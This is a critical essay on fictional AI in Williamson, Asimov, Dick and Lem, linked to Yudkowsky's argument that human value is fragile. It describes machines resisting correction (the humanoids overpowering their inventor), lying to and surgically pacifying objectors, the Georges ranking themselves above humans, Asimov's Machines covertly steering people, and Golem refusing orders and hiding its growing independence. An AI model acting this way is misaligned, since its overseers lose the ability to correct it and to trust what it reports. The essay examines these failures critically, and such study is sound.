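The humanoids give a reason for nearly everything they take away, usually that somebody might get hurt. In the text that Moskowitz reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*, they stop Aurora cooking because stoves are hot and knives are sharp, and they take her sewing needles. They also take her sweets, because even slight overweight shortens life, and her novels, because the characters are unhappy and in danger. Her son loses his football, skates and pocketknife. When Underhill bitterly suggests that the children might have wooden blocks, a humanoid tells him that wood is hard and has splinters, and offers plastic ones. Underhill cannot open his windows, since he might jump, or turn on his bath, since he might drown himself.

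Other activities disappear because people no longer need to do them. Underhill asks for door knobs so he can get into the bathroom without calling a servant. The humanoid answers that human beings don't need to open doors, because its service includes every task. By the same reasoning, nobody needs to run a business. On other planets, the humanoids have closed the laboratories because these can produce dangers, and scholarship has become pointless because the humanoids can answer any question.

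All of this is consistent with "guard men from harm", since knives do cut people. A parent who takes a knife from a toddler reasons the same way, but she also wants the child to learn to cook one day, so she eventually hands the knife back. The humanoids have no such wish to weigh against the danger, so even a very small danger is enough for them to take the knife away.

The directive also requires the humanoids to obey, which might have protected people if obedience had taken higher priority. In practice they obey only minor orders. Underhill orders a humanoid out of his kitchen, and it stays because Aurora has accepted the trial. When she later begs to be rid of them all, another explains that their function is to serve all men for ever.

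Underhill's daughter Gay gives up the violin, although no humanoid forbids her to play. She plans to be a great musician, and her playing has improved since the humanoids took over her lessons. But one evening she tells her father that she is quitting, because however hard she tries she will never be as good as they are. She might have carried on if she had played only to please him, but she wanted to be great, and the humanoids have taken away that hope by playing better than she ever could.

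### How the humanoids make people happy

People who cannot bear this life receive treatment. Sledge, a sick old man who lodges over the Underhills' garage, explains that he invented the humanoids and discovered what they were doing when a stranger broke into his office on Wing IV to kill him. The humanoids dragged the man to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he had a silly grin, remembered his own name, and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids because they made men happy. The humanoids told Sledge that many others had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis.

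The humanoids don't accept complaints as evidence about their service. One tells Underhill that his attempt to break the Prime Directive proves he cannot tell good from evil. By that reasoning, any objection discredits the person who makes it. After an operation the patient stops objecting, and the humanoids can treat his contentment as evidence that the service is good.

Sledge eventually has the operation too. The humanoids tell Underhill that they have removed a benign tumour, which had given the old man the delusion that he invented them. Underhill knows this is a lie. The directive doesn't require the humanoids to tell the truth, so a lie that keeps people calm is consistent with it. In the car home, a humanoid asks him whether he is happy. He is so frightened of surgery that he says he is perfectly happy and that it won't need to operate on him.

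By this point "happiness" has changed its meaning as well. Sledge wanted people to be happy in the ordinary sense, with lives they had reason to be glad of. The humanoids have found that they can produce the feeling directly, without giving people a reason for it.

### Why Sledge cannot correct them

Sledge had good reasons for making the directive permanent. His discovery in physics had led to a war that killed most life on Wing IV. Politicians and adventurers then wanted his robots for new wars on other planets. He had stopped trusting people, so he designed the central brain to resist all human interference and made the directive the basis of its system of relays.

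After the attempt on his life, Sledge toured the planet and saw people with nothing left to do. He went back to change the directive, but the humanoids overpowered and exiled him, telling him he had become as dangerous as any other man. A safeguard that stops bad men from altering a rule also stops a good man from correcting a mistake in it, unless the machine can tell them apart. Sledge had given his machine only the rule to judge by.

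He spends nearly fifty years trying to undo his work. Patrol ships stop his three attempts to bomb the central brain. He publishes his physics on several planets so that people can defend themselves, but the humanoids consider such knowledge dangerous and take those people under their protection before they can use it. With Underhill's help, he then builds a weapon on a kitchen table that should turn the seas of Wing IV into a brief new star from 109 light-years away. Nothing happens when he fires it. The humanoids had known about the weapon and let him finish it because they could use the same process as a source of power. They had learned how to shield the central brain by studying the equipment of the man who came to kill him.

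### What the directive left out

Sledge says he should have included the freedom people needed to live and grow, work and play, risk their lives if they pleased, and choose and take the consequences. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation written for the Libertarian Futurist Society, accordingly treats the story as a warning about benevolence that becomes tyranny.

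Sledge built an order into the relays forbidding the humanoids to touch him, enter the place where he was or interfere with his freedom of action unless he asked. He therefore knew that people would want to keep their freedom around such machines, but he protected only his own. He seems to have assumed that everyone else would be grateful for the humanoids.

Useful work is easier to overlook as a value. Early in the story, before the humanoids reach his house, Underhill mends a sagging screen on the kitchen door and finds himself whistling. He wouldn't have called such work one of his values, and he might well have bought a machine to mend screens if a salesman had offered him one. People often don't realize they wanted to do a job until someone else has taken it over permanently.

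Adding a clause about freedom would have been harder than Sledge's speech suggests. When a humanoid first reprimands Underhill for his driving, he has just run a stop light into cross traffic. He may be entitled to risk his own life, but hardly anyone thinks he is entitled to risk a stranger's, and the clause would need to distinguish the two. Sledge's private exemption is also flawed, because it bars the humanoids from helping him as well as from hindering him. When he collapses after the weapon fails, the humanoid beside him does nothing, and it will not treat him until he gives up the exemption in a whisper. A decent nurse would respect a patient's refusals and still catch him when he fell, but that takes judgement that neither of Sledge's orders contains.

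Williamson also makes the case against the humanoids look easier than it is. Sledge calls futility worse than war, crime, want and death. Two Rivers has little of any of these, so readers see what the Underhills lose and almost nothing of what people elsewhere may have gained. The woman Sledge might have married died in a wartime laboratory accident that the humanoids would have prevented. Even Sledge benefits from them, since he has a healthy colour for the first time in the story the day after he surrenders. Someone whose children were starving might gladly sign the assignment and be right to. The assignment would still be a bad bargain in one respect, because nobody can ever cancel it.

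Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of an edition that prints the story with its sequel, praises the story's "remorseless logic" and finds the later novel more hopeful. The logic is remorseless partly because Williamson gave his machines so little to reason from. Yudkowsky later made a general argument about the effect of leaving out one value.

### The two Georges

Isaac Asimov's robots have better rules. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human beings unless that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Asimov published the Laws in 1942, five years before Williamson's story, and they put preventing harm above obedience, as the humanoids do. Stoddard reads "With Folded Hands" as an example of science fiction writers answering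 one another's stories, and Asimov is the obvious writer for Williamson to have been answering.

Googe (2017), in a University of Georgia thesis, argues that Asimov used his Laws to construct a "practical, behavior-based ethics for both humans and robots" rather than a metaphysics. That description fits most of the stories. But a robot can't follow a rule about how to treat human beings if it can't tell which things are human beings, and in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) two robots must decide what counts as one.

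U.S. Robots has been able to sell its robots only for use in space, where they take orders mostly from trained scientists and engineers. On Earth a robot would meet children, fools and criminals, and the Second Law would require it to obey them all. The company's director of research, Keith Harriman, therefore designs a series of robots called George that begin by obeying everyone and gradually learn to discriminate. When two people give conflicting orders, a George should prefer the one who is fitter by mind, character and knowledge, and ignore outward things such as skin colour.

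Harriman puts the general question to George Ten in the words of the eighth Psalm, "What is Man that thou art mindful of Him?" George Ten says he can get no further unless he can talk to George Nine, the robot built just before him. Together they advise the company to start with little robot birds and insects, which would do ecological work, alarm people less than robots in human shape, and be too simple to need the Laws. Larger robots can follow, they say, once people are used to these. The company takes the advice and puts the Georges in storage.

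The Georges still have a trickle of power, which now and then allows them a few moments of conversation. George Nine asks which of all the reasoning beings George Ten has met is the fittest in mind, character and knowledge. George Ten names George Nine, who objects that he is made of metal. George Ten replies that their instructions to disregard shape and form are stronger than the distinction between metal and flesh. George Nine thinks just as highly of George Ten. They conclude that they are human beings within the meaning of the Three Laws, and that they take priority over human beings of flesh. They are prepared to wait until robots like themselves can act on this conclusion.

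This conclusion is not quite inevitable, although TV Tropes' *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* describes it that way because the robots cannot judge by external appearance. Harriman's test was a way of ranking human beings, and the Georges use it to decide who is one. Similarly, a village show judge who is told to give the marrow prize to the heaviest entry, regardless of colour or skin, must still check that the entry is a marrow.

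The Georges could answer that nobody had told them what a human being was. Harriman asked them to work that out, and he had ruled out looks, which most people would have used to tell a George from a man. Their premise that looks don't decide who is human is also respectable. People have often denied that others were fully human because of how they looked, and were wrong every time. If the Georges really think and have characters, there is a fair case that the First Law should protect them too.

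That would justify adding the Georges to the people the Laws protect, but not putting everybody else below them. The Georges place ordinary people lower because of the ranking Harriman taught them. Ranking makes some sense for orders, because a ship's crew should listen to the captain before a drunken passenger. It makes much less sense for protection, because a lifeguard shouldn't rescue bathers in order of intelligence.

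### Leaving a value out and changing what it refers to

After the Georges' conversation, the Three Laws are still in force, word for word. A robot must still not injure a human being, and must still obey one. But the Georges have changed their answer to who counts as a human being, and therefore who benefits from the Laws. Williamson's humanoids make a different mistake. They never doubt that Underhill is a man, and they devote themselves to him, but their devotion leaves out several of the things he cares about.

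Imagine a rich woman who leaves money for an almshouse to keep the poor of the parish warm and fed. Her first trustees follow the will exactly. They heat the rooms, serve three meals a day, and lock the front door because it is cold outside. They serve the right people but take too narrow a view of what people need. Years later, better-educated trustees reread the will. They unlock the door, buy books and lay out a garden, but after careful study they also conclude that they themselves are the poor of the parish, and they move into the almshouse.

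Different people could notice each mistake. A sensible neighbour who read the will could have asked the first trustees about visitors or walks for the residents. Sledge's colleagues, if he had kept any, could have read his sign and asked what it said about freedom. To catch the second trustees' mistake, someone would have to ask them who they think the poor are, because the will is unchanged and they quote it sincerely. Nobody asks the Georges who counts as human after they have decided, and until then they have given their makers only good advice.

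The mistakes would also need different repairs. The humanoids need more values. The Georges might have a complete set, including the freedom to open one's own doors, but a richer idea of a good human life would only make them look after one another better, and ordinary people would gain nothing.

The humanoids made both mistakes with happiness. They left out freedom, and people became miserable. They then dealt with the misery by operating on people and calling whatever state resulted "happy."

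Neither story is a good model of present AI systems, because the machines in both run on explicit rules. Sledge's directive is built into the relays, and everything the humanoids do follows from its wording. Engineers train a large language model on enormous amounts of human writing and then on examples and feedback. They may also write principles for it, but what the model learns from them may differ slightly from what the engineers wrote. Because its training text includes so much about sweets and locked doors, the model is less likely than a humanoid to need telling that people care about them. Engineers could therefore learn much less about the model's behavior from a careful reading of its written rules than Sledge could have learned about the humanoids from his.

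The Georges are a closer comparison because the company built in their Laws, but they learned their judgement about people, and that judgement decides what the Laws mean. Even so, they reach their conclusion through a short, tidy argument in words that a reader can check. An engineer looking for the same change in a trained network might find no written argument that produced it.

### From each person to all of humanity

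Asimov had changed what the First Law refers to once before, more gently, in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In it, four computers called the Machines run the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, is worried because they seem to be making small errors. A steel company produces more than it can sell, and work on a canal in Mexico falls behind. Byerley suspects that members of an anti-robot society are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them.

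Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that the Machines expect this disobedience and allow for it. They make the errors deliberately, so that the society's members lose posts or some business, just enough to keep them from doing damage. A robot that strictly applied the First Law couldn't do this, because doing so harms particular people. Calvin explains that the Machines now follow a broader version of the law, which forbids them to harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm.

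This time the wording itself has changed, and the new wording still covers everyone. The men who lost their jobs are still part of humanity, and the Machines hurt them as little as they can. But the Law no longer guarantees any individual protection from harm. Under the old Law, a man could say "you are harming me" and a robot would have to stop. A Machine can reply that humanity as a whole is better off, and he has no way to check. Byerley can't check either, because the Machines will correct for whatever he does about it.

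No one knows what the Machines are aiming at, either. Calvin says that people have never known what would be best for humanity in the long run, and that the Machines do know but will not tell us. They may be leading us back to farming or on to bigger cities. Byerley calls this horrible, while Calvin calls it wonderful. She is a fairly good witness, since she predicted how the Machines would behave, but she has always preferred robots to people and admits that she doesn't know the goal either. People in 2052 are much better off than the Underhills in one way, since they still do the work and believe, wrongly, that they are running things.

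### Andrew Martin asks permission

In *The Complete Robot*, Asimov put the Georges' story next to "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) under the heading "Two Climaxes". Both are about a robot who comes to count as human. In the 1976 story, Andrew Martin is a household robot with a gift for carving wood. He earns money, buys his freedom from the family he serves, and starts wearing clothes. Over many decades he replaces his metal body with an organic one and asks the world's legislature to declare him a man.

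The legislators will not recognize Andrew as a man while his brain is immortal, so he arranges an operation that will slowly drain it and kill him within about a year. The surgeon, a robot, refuses at first because it may not harm a human being, and Andrew has to remind it that he is a robot too. The operation is legal because he still has the classification he is trying to escape. He lives just long enough to hear the world's president declare him a man on his two-hundredth birthday.

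Andrew and the Georges both want the word "human" to include them. The Georges redefine it between themselves, in a storeroom, and put themselves first. Andrew asks humans to extend it to him, accepts their refusals for decades, and takes nothing from them when they agree. Because he asks, they can tell him if he is wrong about himself.

Still, mortality is a strange thing to ask of him. A woman who stopped ageing tomorrow would still be human, as would Heinlein's Howards if they lived for ever. Mortality doesn't show what he cares about either. He was already fond of the Martins' younger daughter, whom he called Little Miss, when she was a child, and he had wanted freedom for more than a century, while his brain still could not die. The operation persuades the legislators because it removes the immortality they envied and because they can see what he has sacrificed. As he loses consciousness,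 he tries to hold on to the thought that he is a man, but it slips away, and his last thought is of Little Miss.

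## Machines with no human goals: Dick's "Second Variety" and Lem's The Invincible and Golem XIV

Andrew Martin cares about particular people, and even Williamson's humanoids try to look after people. Other writers of the period imagined successors with no such attachment, either machines with no concerns at all or minds that understand us well but want something else. Stanisław Lem, a Polish novelist, gave the fullest account of both kinds. His novel *The Invincible* (1964) describes mindless machines on a distant planet, and *Golem XIV*, which he began publishing in 1973 and completed in 1981, presents the lectures of a military computer that turns to philosophy. Philip K. Dick had come close to imagining the mindless kind a decade before *The Invincible*.

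### Dick's claws

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) describes a war between the United Nations and the Soviet Union that has turned most of the Earth to ash. The UN side is winning because of the claws, small machines that sense body heat and attack the throat with spinning blades. Automatic underground factories build, repair and improve them, and people keep well away. Each UN soldier wears a tab on his wrist that gives off radiation and stops any claw that comes near.

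In "Second Variety," the tab, a bracelet that keeps the claws from attacking its wearer, is the only part of the system that serves the generals' goal of winning the war. The claws kill anything warm and can't tell an American from a Russian, so they will kill any man who has lost his tab. When the factories begin designing new types without human help, they line them with lead, and the tabs don't work against them.

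The new types look like people, including a wounded soldier on a crutch and a small boy called David with a teddy bear. Soldiers take them into the bunkers out of pity, and the first one inside lets in the rest. Major Hendricks, an American officer, wonders whether he is watching "the race to come after man". A Polish soldier answers that these are only machines with a job. At the end, Hendricks gives the last rocket to a young woman named Tasso and tells her how to find the Moon Base, where the surviving governments are. Then he sees several more Tassos walking towards him. He realizes that the bomb she used earlier against other claws was made for that purpose, and he feels a little better because the varieties are already arming against one another.

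It is a poor consolation, since the claws will reach the Moon first. But it does answer the Polish soldier. The war the claws were built for is nearly over, and they are starting another among themselves, although nobody ever gave them the job of destroying other claws.

Tasso is a doubtful example of a machine without concerns. She calls a pistol beautiful while cleaning it. Just before take-off, when she has the signal code and no longer needs to charm anyone, she tells Hendricks that people have always built fine things. She may be mocking him, or still acting a part. If she means it, the claws at least appreciate good engineering.

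### Regis III

In *The Invincible*, machines have been without masters for millions of years. The crew of the space cruiser *Invincible* land on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*. They find life in the sea but none on land. The *Condor*'s crew are dead, and EBSCO's summary says they seem to have died of natural causes, though one scientist suspects mass insanity. Rohan, the first officer, explores what look like abandoned cities. Then a man from another search party comes back with no memory, and a cloud of sparkling black crystals engulfs a prospecting team's scout craft. Rohan finds most of the team in a stupor and four men missing.

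The cloud consists of tiny metal machines that the crew call flies. A few can do very little, but they gather into a swarm when threatened. According to the review *'The Invincible' by Stanisław Lem* (2019), a blast of electromagnetic radiation from such a swarm had wiped the memories of the *Condor*'s crew and left them as helpless as babies. Presumably they died because they no longer knew how to look after themselves.

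Dr Lauda, one of the scientists on the *Invincible*, suggests that the flies descend from machines brought to Regis III millions of years ago by visitors from the constellation Lyra, who were escaping an exploding star. The visitors died, but their machines survived. The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles explains the rest of the hypothesis in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, her foreword to the 2020 edition, reprinted in the MIT Press Reader. The machines could build modified versions of themselves, and they fought both the native life and one another. They came to run on sunlight, and the small ones lasted because they needed less of it.

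A machine that small has no room for much of a brain, but the flies compensate by acting together. Hayles points out that later research on artificial life supports Lem. In simulations of a shoal, each fish responds only to the four or five nearest to it, by rules that take a few lines of code. When the fish closest to a predator turns away, its neighbours follow, and the whole shoal escapes without any fish having a plan for it.

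Intelligence also takes a lot of resources. Hayles lists what it requires in humans, including a long childhood and a great deal of care for each individual. The benefits have outweighed these demands on Earth, but they need not do so everywhere. On Regis III, a machine that could think would have needed more sunlight than one that could not, and it could have done nothing that a swarm couldn't do with less energy.

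### How competition removes a purpose

Lauda's hypothesis explains how a purpose can vanish without anyone rejecting it. Suppose some of the visitors' machines were built to heat the cabins. After the crew dies, they go on heating the cabins and building copies of themselves, and occasionally a copy is slightly faulty. One faulty machine doesn't heat the cabins and saves one per cent of its energy, so it builds a hundred copies in the time a heating machine builds ninety-nine. After a thousand generations at that rate, its descendants would outnumber those of one heating machine by more than twenty thousand to one. Once metal or sunlight runs short, the machines that heat the cabins will probably die out.

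The cabins go cold because heating them never helped a machine build another machine. None of these machines has turned against the crew or changed its goals. In del Rey's story, Jorgen had to order his robots to forget humanity, but nobody gives such an order here.

A purpose can outlast this kind of competition if serving it helps the machines survive. If the visitors had told their machines to defend themselves, the flies might still be doing so, but only because flies that defend themselves last longer, whatever the visitors wanted. Competition can even remove the ability to have purposes, because a mind that could care about the visitors would also use up energy.

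This outcome occurs only if copying errors affect the machines' purpose, serving that purpose puts a machine at a disadvantage, something the machines need is scarce, and nobody stops the ones that shirk. The visitors could have built machines that checked every new copy against a master plan and scrapped any that differed. Lem would probably have doubted that such checks could hold for millions of years. In *Golem XIV*, his computer traces every species on Earth to genetic copying that is only "very nearly" perfect.

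Lem is much vaguer about how the machines on Regis III reproduce. Hayles says he explains only the minimum, and compares him to the mathematician John von Neumann, who faced a similar problem and imagined metal parts floating on a lake and assembling themselves. Lauda's hypothesis is also only a best guess about events that no human saw.

### Rohan's walk

Four men are missing and almost certainly dead. Horpach, the captain, asks Rohan to decide whether to risk another man's life to find out if any of them is still alive. Hayles shows that this is a hard choice only for someone who believes that each life is precious, that each person is irreplaceable, and that the crew must be able to trust their friends to come for them. None of this is true of the flies, which are nearly identical and easily replaced. She concludes that the struggle on Regis III is between different values as well as different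 forms of life.

I think this credits the flies with too much. Something is a value only if it matters to somebody. A swarm doesn't go back for a damaged fly, but that doesn't show it has values, since a river doesn't go back for spilt water either. Each fly has very little in it that could care about anything, which is better evidence that nothing matters to them than their origin in a struggle for survival. We have such an origin too, and plenty matters to us.

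While crossing the planet on foot, Rohan concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us". Hayles reads this as Lem's own challenge to the habit of putting humans at the centre of everything.

His conclusion is also a good argument against fighting the cloud. People fight to make an enemy give in, to punish it, or to protect themselves. The cloud cannot give in and would not know it was being punished, and the crew can protect themselves more easily by leaving.

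But Rohan can think this way because he has a ship and Regis III is not his home. The visitors from Lyra had lost their home, and the same advice would not have helped them or the survivors in Dick's ruined Normandy.

### The strategist that declined

Lem wrote *Golem XIV* as a scholarly edition of a computer's lectures, with a foreword by a fictional MIT scientist, Irving Creve. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Creve tells how the United States tried to build a supreme strategist that would guarantee American power over the whole planet. Programs bred new programs at night in a federal computer network, and sixty-five generations took barely ten years. Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony* (roughly "Reason Set Free"), treats Golem as an example of the technological singularity, the point at which machines improve faster than people can follow, and the breeding programme fits that description.

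The builders wanted the machines to serve the national interest, uphold the principles of the Constitution and obey the President. They built these values in, as natural selection built in the sexual urge, so that a machine might change its opinions but still be unable to get rid of the urge to obey. They did not teach the values as moral lessons because a pupil can reconsider a lesson.

Professor Eldon Patch warned that this would not hold, because a sufficiently intelligent computer could cross an "axiological threshold" (axiology is the study of values) and question every principle its makers had instilled. If it could not defy an order openly, it would find a way around it. Officials tried to discredit him. A later model with supposedly "unimpeachable morals" then passed tests designed to lead it astray, and public anxiety died down.

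Golem XII refused to work with a general after measuring his intelligence. Golem XIV told the general staff that it had no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world, and threats to dismantle it made no difference. Honest Annie, a still more powerful machine, took nine months of instruction and then stopped answering. The Army's own computer declared that the best guarantee of peace was universal disarmament, and a general tried to assault it. The government had spent 276 billion dollars on the machines, which wanted to do philosophy, and it eventually lent Golem XIV and Honest Annie to MIT permanently.

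Golem lost its makers' values by thinking about them, not through competition for sunlight. The Pentagon tried to fix its machines' values as firmly as Sledge fixed his directive in "With Folded Hands", but failed. Most readers will be relieved, since Golem refused to help draw up plans for nuclear attack.

Golem XIV refuses military work because it is absorbed in philosophy, not out of mercy. People benefit from the refusal only incidentally, and Golem may not notice if someone else threatens them again.

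Golem also did not tell its builders that it was turning from their machine into its own builder, as an anonymous writer who takes their side complains in a second introduction. When a congressional committee asked about this, Golem compared itself to Daedalus, who had not told King Minos what feathers and wax could do.

### The lecture on man

Golem's first lecture is about human beings. Its main claim is that "the meaning of the transmitter is the transmission". The transmitters are living bodies, which transmit the genetic code. A body that fails to pass on the code leaves nothing behind, so selection shapes bodies only for this task. The second claim is that species come from mistakes in copying. The third is that living things are less well made than the code that makes them. Golem finds an alga far better engineered than an eagle, because the alga turns starlight directly into life,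 while the eagle has to eat mice, which eat roots.

In Golem's account, the human brain arose to control large bodies that had become too disorderly to run themselves, and it served the code without knowing its own purpose. Humans then lost most of the instincts that guide other animals and replaced them with cultures, inventing rules and values that they attributed to gods and spirits. Golem thinks this pretence was necessary because people stop obeying such rules once they see that they made them up.

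*The Selfish Gene* (2015), on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, credits him with reaching the idea of the selfish gene a few years before Richard Dawkins's book. Lem made the same claim in a comment on Golem. The computer itself is more modest, since it credits molecular biologists with the view that the code matters more than the organism and presents only its third claim as new.

Our purposes can be our own even if Golem's account is right. Natural selection helps explain why parents worry, but a woman who sits up all night with a feverish child is worried about the child, not secretly about her chromosomes. Golem describes the genetic code as a letter that nobody wrote and nobody will receive, so the code has no purposes that she could be serving.

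Golem concedes a good deal of this. It asks whether creatures that began as a mistake must think their lives worthless, and remarks that it began as a mistake too. It says that bad technology is not a moral evil, and that any point at which we say technical facts become ethical ones would be arbitrary. If Golem is right, we can't conclude anything about whether affection is worth having from its low opinion of the heart as a pump.

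Golem nevertheless wants people to give up a great deal. In his comment, Lem says that the computer regards all human emotion, and the principles people draw from the Gospels, as redundant, and thinks that human beings should "abandon the human being" to become more intelligent. Lem disagrees and says nobody could propose this seriously, but he shares many of Golem's views about humanity's accidental origin. These positions are consistent, because the origin of our feelings doesn't settle their worth, just as the origin of the ideals of Jorgen's robots doesn't settle the worth of those ideals.

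### What Golem has left

While writing the lecture, Lem concluded that a mind can be separated from a personality. Golem has no character of its own. It can take on any character in conversation, but keeping one would limit its thinking. Creve explains that it has no emotions either, but imitates them to help people understand it. The only trait it shares with us is a cool, purely intellectual curiosity.

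This is almost the machine that Campbell's traveller ordered in *Twilight*, and Creve describes what it is like to know one. He owes Golem some of the best moments of his life and has grown attached to it. Golem takes no notice of his attachment and seems to him helpless when faced with it. He thinks most people would find a single point of contact with Golem too little.

Curiosity is therefore the only human motive Golem still has. Lem does not explain why it survived if Golem could question all the principles its builders gave it. Perhaps a mind has to be curious to question its principles, so curiosity would be the last motive it could lose.

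Creve's colleague Richard Popp believes that Golem takes no interest in people because it can learn nothing essential from them. Creve thinks Golem is very interested in the species, but not in any particular person. Golem says in passing that it talks to people because its thoughts come back from them changed, "usually to surprise me". A good chess player might play beginners for the same reason, to see moves that no expert would make.

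Lem also needed Golem to speak. Honest Annie may be the more remarkable machine, but she gives no lectures that could fill a book. In *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu*, the Polish scholar Borkowski asks whether Lem returned to the lecture and the sermon because, for all their faults, nothing better was available. Golem similarly explains that it uses parables for its listeners' benefit and doesn't need them itself.

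### Incomprehensible or only undescribed

Creve reports that Golem grew more indifferent to people partly because it could not convey to them many of the things it valued most. So Golem does value something, even if Popp thinks otherwise. These things might be beyond any human's understanding, or Lem might not have described them. The reader cannot tell which, because an author cannot describe a goal that no human could understand, and can only have someone report that it exists. Lem admitted that the views Golem does express are generally his own, magnified.

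People living near such a machine would not need to fully understand its goals. A child of four cannot follow her mother's work as a tax lawyer, but she can learn that it ends at six and that the family will not have to give away the dog because of it. MIT needs similar knowledge about Golem, and Creve provides it when he says that Golem has no interest in power and that humanity is therefore in no danger of being taken over.

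This is less reassuring than Creve thinks. He is judging by what Golem has shown people, and Golem has already hidden its independence from its builders. Besides, Stapledon's Great Brains wanted knowledge rather than power, and they were still deadly to the people who lived with them.

Golem's listeners cannot tell from its remarks about right and wrong whether it has a conscience. It tells them that it once felt sorry for them, until it got used to them, and that a massacre throughout the galaxies would not justify human beings in committing genocide. From a person, these remarks would suggest a conscience, but Golem puts on feelings to make itself clear, so it may only be choosing words its listeners will understand.

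In Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the computer plans its own end and then stops speaking, and the scientists looking after it never learn why. It may have destroyed itself, moved on to thoughts that left no attention for visitors, or broken down, and its silence would be much the same in each case.

### An empty house and a closed one

If a man comes home after many years abroad and finds ivy growing through the kitchen, he has lost the house and nobody has gained it. If a stranger is living there with the shutters closed, he has lost it just as completely, but he cannot tell whether the loss is a waste, because the stranger may be mistreating a prisoner or writing a great symphony.

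If Lauda is right, the mechanical flies that have taken over the land on Regis III in *The Invincible* have no minds, and the planet is not for anyone. Rohan's remark that not everything is for us is then less generous than it sounds, because there is no one else for the planet to be for. Nick Bostrom later imagined a whole society like this, rich and busy but with nobody in it to benefit. Lem's Golem does have a mind, but it has replaced humanity only as the most intelligent being on Earth and left people to run the rest.

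Stapledon's promise to put beings better than man first could never apply to the flies, because there is nobody among them who could be better. It might apply to Golem, but people would first have to find out whether Golem is better than man, and Golem decides how much they learn. Unlike Rohan facing the cloud, people can at least argue with Golem, though they would have no way to make it listen.

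The two cases are easy to tell apart in Lem's books because Lauda explains the flies and Golem talks. Honest Annie is harder to classify because she is silent. Some of Creve's colleagues believe that humans, Golem and Annie stand on three ascending levels of intellect, which would make her silence a sign of how far she has gone beyond us. A visitor who had not heard the theory might suppose that she was broken. Golem tried several times to communicate with her. Its attempts apparently did not fail completely, but the results disappointed it, and it still regarded her as an unsolved problem.

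## The argument that human value is fragile

Golem XIV wanted to understand things, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned readers against reasoning from fiction, thinks that most minds more powerful than ours would have less interesting goals. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values reliably and in detail. It must also inherit what he calls metamorals, which seem to be the standards people use to criticise and improve their morals. Writers on AI now use "fragility of value" for the general claim that losing or distorting even one part of human values can leave a future worth almost nothing.

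Yudkowsky is happy for our successors to be unlike us. If things go right, he expects a galaxy of beings who look nothing like people, trade goods we can't picture and enjoy things he could never share. He expects the future to be dull if our successors don't inherit human values.

The essay is more a conclusion than a full argument, though its main steps are clear. Yudkowsky says that a proper defence would require going back over three quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

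### How the argument runs

A machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Making it more intelligent makes it better at getting paperclips. In reply to the common objection that a superintelligent machine would notice its goal was silly and rewrite it, Yudkowsky argues that the standard by which paperclips are silly exists only in human brains. The machine would evaluate a change of goal by how many paperclips resulted, and abandoning the goal would result in far fewer.

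Human values are a product of evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, but it gave people many separate wants rather than a single wish for descendants. They want company, sweet food and new experiences, for example, because wanting these things tended to help their ancestors reproduce. People want them for their own sake, even when they no longer help anyone to reproduce. A mind with a different history would have no particular reason to want the same things.

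Yudkowsky thinks most powerful minds would not get bored as humans do, although a dislike of repetition might seem universal because any mind that has to learn about the world must try new things. Suppose a woman moves to a town with twenty cafés and expects to eat lunch there ten thousand times. If she cares only about the quality of each lunch, she should try every café once or twice and then go to the best one for the rest of her life. Exploring would take up less than one per cent of her lunches. A real woman would soon tire of eating at the same café, so her boredom would make her explore far more than an efficient search requires. Yudkowsky expects most powerful minds to explore only as much as efficiency requires. The woman would need to explore again if the cafés changed hands, but a mind that already knew everything relevant would have no need to explore.

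Human value has some parts whose absence ruins the rest. The argument depends mostly on Yudkowsky's examples of this, which need to be examined more closely.

Finally, a powerful mind will not restore something it doesn't want. If one person loses interest in music, her friends can still take her to a concert, but nobody can make the only mind with any power listen. Stapledon's Great Brains did bring back love and art, but only because they had decided that full knowledge required them.

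### Three minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky describes three minds that have nearly all of our values. One lacks only boredom, so it finds the best single experience it can construct and replays it forever.

Another successor knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that these feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these. Williamson's humanoids used surgery to produce a crude version of this.

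The remaining mind values everything humans value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so no one enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

If it is possible, this last case is the most convincing, because almost everything we call good is good for somebody, and here there is nobody. The case of the missing boredom is weaker. Suppose the repeated experience is that of a father whose lost daughter has just walked through the door, and each time feels to him like the first. Most people would call this a dreadful waste of a galaxy, but it is much harder to believe that it is no better than a galaxy of paperclips, because the father is overjoyed every time. A future can therefore be much better than nothing even if it is worth almost nothing compared with what we might have had.

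All three minds lack a whole part of human value. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith repeats an observation by Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, that such gaps are rather specific ways of being slightly different from us. Yudkowsky himself says that only some single losses would destroy everything. But Carlsmith also quotes a stronger claim from him. Yudkowsky thinks that if someone began to introduce small errors into an exact, thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what a machine built from it would fall rapidly. The three minds don't support this claim, since they show what happens when a part is missing, not when every part is present but slightly wrong.

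The best argument Carlsmith has seen for the stronger claim is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Suppose a restaurant owner pays her cook according to how many plates come back empty. Among the things an ordinary cook might do, better food leaves emptier plates. A cook with unlimited ingenuity would consider many more options, such as serving a single pea or feeding the dinners to a dog. The option that leaves the emptiest plates probably doesn't involve good food, because empty plates and good food go together only among the ordinary options. Similarly, acting on slightly wrong values might lead to much the same choices as acting on the right ones, until something very powerful searches every possible arrangement of matter for the one that scores highest by those values.

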